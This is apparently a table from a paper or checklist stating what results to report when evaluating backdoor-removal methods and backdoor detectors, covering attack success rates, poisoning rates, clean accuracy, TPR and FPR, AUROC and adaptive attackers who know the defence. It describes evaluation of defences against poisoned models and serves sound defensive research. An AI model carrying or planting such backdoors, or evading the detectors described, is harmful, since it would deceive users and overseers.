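| Test models | attacks, poisoning rates, networks and number of models; how many attacks worked before the repair | the same, plus the number of clean models and how they were trained |
| Defender's data | number and source of clean examples, drawn independently of the poisoned ones | number and source of the reference models or inputs |
| Choice of setting | candidate strengths, the rule for choosing, and whether it used the trigger | the threshold, and the models or inputs used to set it |
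| Main result | ASR without target-class inputs, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, each before and after | TPR and FPR at the chosen threshold, with the counts behind them |
| Other settings | ASR and clean accuracy at every strength | AUROC, and TPR at an FPR of 1% and 5% |
| Clean models | ASR before the repair; accuracy lost in the repair | upper bound on the FPR; false alarms on models from other training recipes |
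| Weakest results | worst attack, worst model and worst class; number of runs with no qualifying setting | TPR and AUROC on the hardest group of backdoors |
| Variation | spread over repeated runs and separately trained models | standard error, counting models and not repeated runs |
| Further checks | ASR after relearning, beside that of a clean model | share of alarms that would be real at several prevalences |
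| Adaptive attacker | ASR when the attacker knows the repair | TPR when the attacker knows the detector |
| Running time | time per model, and the hardware | time per model or input, and the hardware |
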